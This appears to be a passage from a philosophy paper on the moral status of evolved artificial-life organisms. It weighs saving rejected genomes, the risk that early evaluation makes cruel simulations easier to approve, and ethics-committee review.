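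A designer who is still unsure whether discarding an organism wrongs it can save every rejected genome. A run that rejects 900 candidates in each of 2,000 generations would leave 1.8 million genomes to save. If each has 54 numbers, as in MorphoNAS, and each number takes eight bytes, they fit in less than a gigabyte. The disadvantage is that someone could later grow the organisms that would suffer most.

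### Making a harmful project look acceptable

Even if discarding an embryo doesn't wrong it, early evaluation could make a cruel simulation easier to approve. A research group could tell an ethics committee that its method prevents 90% of the sentient lives, and the committee might overlook what happens to the other 10%. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research that could create artificial consciousness, and someone who agrees with him would presumably reject the project with or without early evaluation.

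Thiel and colleagues point out a similar problem with replacement, one of the "three Rs" of animal research. If the models that replace animals became complex enough, they might deserve moral consideration too. A simulation could then count as a humane replacement for animal experiments and still cause suffering.

The strength of the objection depends on how much early evaluation raises a project's chance of approval. If early evaluation cuts the number of sentient lives to a tenth and the remaining lives are no worse than before, the expected number of lives rises only if approval becomes more than ten times as likely. A project with a 5% chance of approval would need more than a 50% chance. If the chance was already 10% or more, early evaluation can't increase the expected number of lives in that project, though it might still encourage other projects.

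Supporters of early evaluation can also ask whether the simulation should run at all. Drescher, for instance, thinks that a well-designed superintelligence would avoid evolutionary simulations detailed enough to involve sentience unless they were necessary. Thiel and colleagues suggest that ethics committees may need to review some artificial life research, as they do animal research. Such a committee could require early evaluation in every project without counting the lives it prevents in the project's favor. The committee would then have to judge whether the results justified the suffering of the organisms that matured.
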